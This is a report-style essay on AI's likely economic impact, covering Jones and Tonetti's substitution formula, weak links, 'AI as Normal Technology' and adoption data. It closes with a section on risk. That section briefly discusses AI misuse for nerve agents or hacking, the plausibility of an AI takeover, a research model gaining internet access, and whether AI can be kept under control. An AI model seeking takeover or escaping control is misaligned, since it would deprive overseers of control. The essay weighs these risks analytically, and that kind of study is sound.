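### Labour is a much larger share than electricity

The main reply to the marginality argument starts with how much of the economy AI might affect. Electricity accounts for only about 1.7% of American output, while workers earn about two thirds of it. A technology that could replace workers would therefore act on a share of the economy about forty times as large as electricity's.

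The cost-share rule can't handle a change that big, so Jones and Tonetti, two Stanford economists, derive a formula for the extreme case in which machines do certain tasks without limit and for free:

*output after ÷ output before = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))*

Here *s* is the share of total spending on those tasks. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how well more of one kind of task can make up for a shortage of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and even an infinite amount of one adds only a limited amount to output. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 in their main calculations, so tasks are poor substitutes for each other. They work out the software and cognitive rows of this table, and the other two rows use the same formula.

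| What machines do for free, without limit | Share of output | Gain if σ = 0.3 | Gain if σ = 0.5 | Gain if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity supply | 1.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% | 5% |
| Software | 2% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| All cognitive work | 33% | 19% | 50% | 238% |
| All work | 67% | 60% | 200% | 2,600% |

Electricity and software hardly matter in any column. Cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer, adds at least 19%, about nine years of ordinary growth at 2% a year. For larger shares the answer depends mostly on σ, which economists can only estimate from past changes far smaller than this one.

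The formula also holds fixed the output of the tasks that machines don't take over, so the people who used to do cognitive work produce nothing afterwards. In this example they are half of the workforce, measured by pay. If they all moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the model with σ at 0.3 would give a gain of about 48% instead of 19%. Lawyers can't quickly become electricians, so the lower figure is a better guide to the first years and the higher one to the long run.

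The reply is therefore correct that the nuclear comparison understates what AI could do, but only for AI that can replace workers. For AI that helps them with a few tasks, Acemoglu's method is still the right one, and the gain may be as small as he estimates.

### Jones's weak links

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) accepts that AI may be able to do everything a person can do and calls it probably the most transformative technology of the modern era, but he still expects only modest growth for a decade or two. He notes that American output per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics, computers and the internet. People now have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but their productivity has not risen in proportion.

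He explains this with *weak links*, the tasks that hold back the rest of a process because nothing can replace them. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. The same idea explains why there are more radiologists, and why they earn more, than in 2016, when the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals to stop training them. Radiologists do more than read scans, so software that reads scans makes the rest of their work more valuable.

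Jones and Tonetti simulated how fast machines might take over tasks, including research tasks. If machines improve relative to people at the rate seen across American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes then explode before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

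The slow scenario would look like marginality for a working lifetime, while the fast one would be the largest economic change on record. The simulation cannot show which is more likely. The historical estimates behind the simulation are also weak, because the two economists asked ChatGPT which tasks machines took over in each period, a step they call "heroic". They mark the paper as preliminary.

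Critics think even the fast scenario is too slow. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because automation will come earlier than Jones allows. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI developers to how seriously they take weak links.

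In one of Jones and Tonetti's examples, people must always do 5% of tasks and machines do the rest for free. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3, output would be about 3.6 times as large, equivalent to about 65 years of ordinary growth, which is far from marginal. Weak links limit both the speed and the eventual size of AI's effect on the economy, but that effect may still be very large. In slides for a talk on the same essay, Jones says he expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

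### Normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reached a similar view by studying how organisations take up new tools. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person or firm deciding to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which can require changes to firms, laws and social habits.

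Different things limit the speed of each stage, and a better model removes few of these limits. American air traffic control still depends on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI is being introduced into workplaces that earlier software has already improved, so the tasks it speeds up are often not the ones that cause delay.

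The title *AI as Normal Technology* misleads some readers. The newsletter of the same name compares AI with electricity and says it will not become "a niche like crypto". *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, an essay by a puzzled reader, interprets the paper as predicting a gradual path over several decades to something very like human-level AI. By this report's definitions, the paper predicts a slow transformation, which neither Concorde nor nuclear power achieved.

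Narayanan and Kapoor insist that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view. Their thesis is therefore safe from the benchmark results that trouble believers in non-arrival, but it is also harder to test. They say its core is almost a tautology for many readers.

"AI as Normal Technology" does make some risky claims. It holds that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. It also does not expect AI that improves itself to get past the limits outside the software, and it concedes that its whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if such self-improvement happens. Part of its position is therefore a claim about non-arrival, although the economic part can stand without it.

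### What people use and what they produce

Data on use can support almost any of these views, depending on which figure one picks. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, reports that 40% of American adults use generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Even if people produced twice as much in those hours, labour output would rise by at most 3.5%.

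ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months and took roughly another year to reach 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose one on a given day. That figure is weaker evidence of slow diffusion than it looks, because much of the barrier was that users had to pick these models from a menu few of them opened. Use rose sharply as soon as GPT-5 began to choose the model automatically.

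The share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). At that pace, about half a percentage point a month, half of firms would use it in a little under five years. The survey doesn't measure how extensively they use it.

AI's effects should appear first in software, because programmers adopted it early and the models are good at coding. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports Demirer, Musolff and Yang's finding that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. People still have to decide what to build, review the code, and find users. This fits Jones's weak links argument well. It also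 fits the slow payoff from the electric motor, so we can infer little about the next twenty years from a gap between activity and output in the first few.

On this evidence, AI sceptics have a stronger case for marginality than for non-arrival. AI's capabilities have exceeded most forecasts, but its effect on the national economy is still small, and economists can explain why. A small effect so far is equally consistent with a slow transformation, however, and labour's large share of income is a strong reason to expect a larger effect if AI becomes able to replace workers. The sceptic's safest claim is that the effect will be modest for ten or twenty years. To claim that it will stay modest, a sceptic would have to argue that AI will never replace much labour, which is a non-arrival argument, or be very confident that tasks are poor substitutes for each other.

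### From small effects to small risks

Nuclear reactors never transformed the economy, but nuclear weapons gave a few governments the power to destroy cities within hours. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in 1945, years before any reactor supplied a public grid, so the danger didn't depend on the technology's commercial success. This precedent weakens the argument, made by some people who expect AI to stay economically marginal, that AI therefore can't be very dangerous.

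AI may be a worse case than nuclear power. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that technical steps separate civil from military nuclear programmes. A country can run a power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from used fuel, and inspectors can look for those activities. Harmless and harmful AI can't be separated this way, because a system that helps chemists design drugs could also help someone make a nerve agent. Even a small civil AI industry would therefore produce systems that could be used for harm.

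Dourado argues that housing, energy, transport and health care suffer mainly from bad rules and politics, which better software can't fix. He adds that the media industry, which AI could transform, is only about 2% of world output. Some of his readers conclude that, if he is right, AI might hardly change the economy until it is powerful enough to take over. Hanson's two statistics could then look normal until it was too late, so they would be a poor warning of a takeover even though they would be a good test of marginality.

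This reasoning depends on AI gaining dangerous abilities while planning rules still hold it back. That is possible for abilities such as hacking, which need no permit. A full takeover is harder to believe, because it would need control over the same slow physical world that holds back the economic gains.

Jones argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because damage to one link can stop the whole chain. In the formula above, with σ at 0.3, unlimited free electricity would raise output by 0.7%, while losing 90% of the supply for a year would cut it by nearly half. An attacker who disabled the grid could therefore do great harm, even if emergency measures reduced the loss. Jones's own examples are a criminal who uses AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

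The sceptic can reasonably answer that an AI system can cause accidents only where people have connected it to something important, and Narayanan and Kapoor find that diffusion is slowest in safety-critical work. In 2024 about 12% of American doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, one percentage point more than the year before. Slow adoption also gives people time to notice errors while the damage is still small, as airlines and regulators did with early jets. If AI earns little, developers will also struggle to pay for ever larger training runs.

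That answer works best for accidents in ordinary use. It works less well for deliberate misuse, since one capable group with one copy of a model could be enough. It also fails where the danger arises before a product exists. The OpenAI system that gained limited internet access in September was a research model, so that access did not depend on customer adoption. Governments can also pay for dangerous systems that no market would support, as they did with the atomic bomb.

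Narayanan and Kapoor base their view of safety on more than slow adoption. They argue that people can keep AI systems under control even without giving them the right goals, and that society can become more resilient to misuse. They regard these arguments as largely separate from their economic ones and think it coherent to accept one set without the other. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they reply to a critic who accepts their economics but not their views on safety. They argue that trying to stop dangerous AI from spreading is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads the defences across society.

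Jones calculates how much to spend on safety from the usual American value of 10 million dollars per death prevented. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about 100,000 dollars to each person. Spread over twenty years, that is 5,000 dollars a year, or roughly 5% of national output. If the risk were one in ten thousand, the same method would justify about 0.05%, some 15 billion dollars a year in the United States. Jones admits he leaves out how well the spending would work, which could lower both figures a great deal. The rate of economic growth does not enter the calculation, so a sceptic who wants to spend less has to argue that the risk is small or that the money would do little good.
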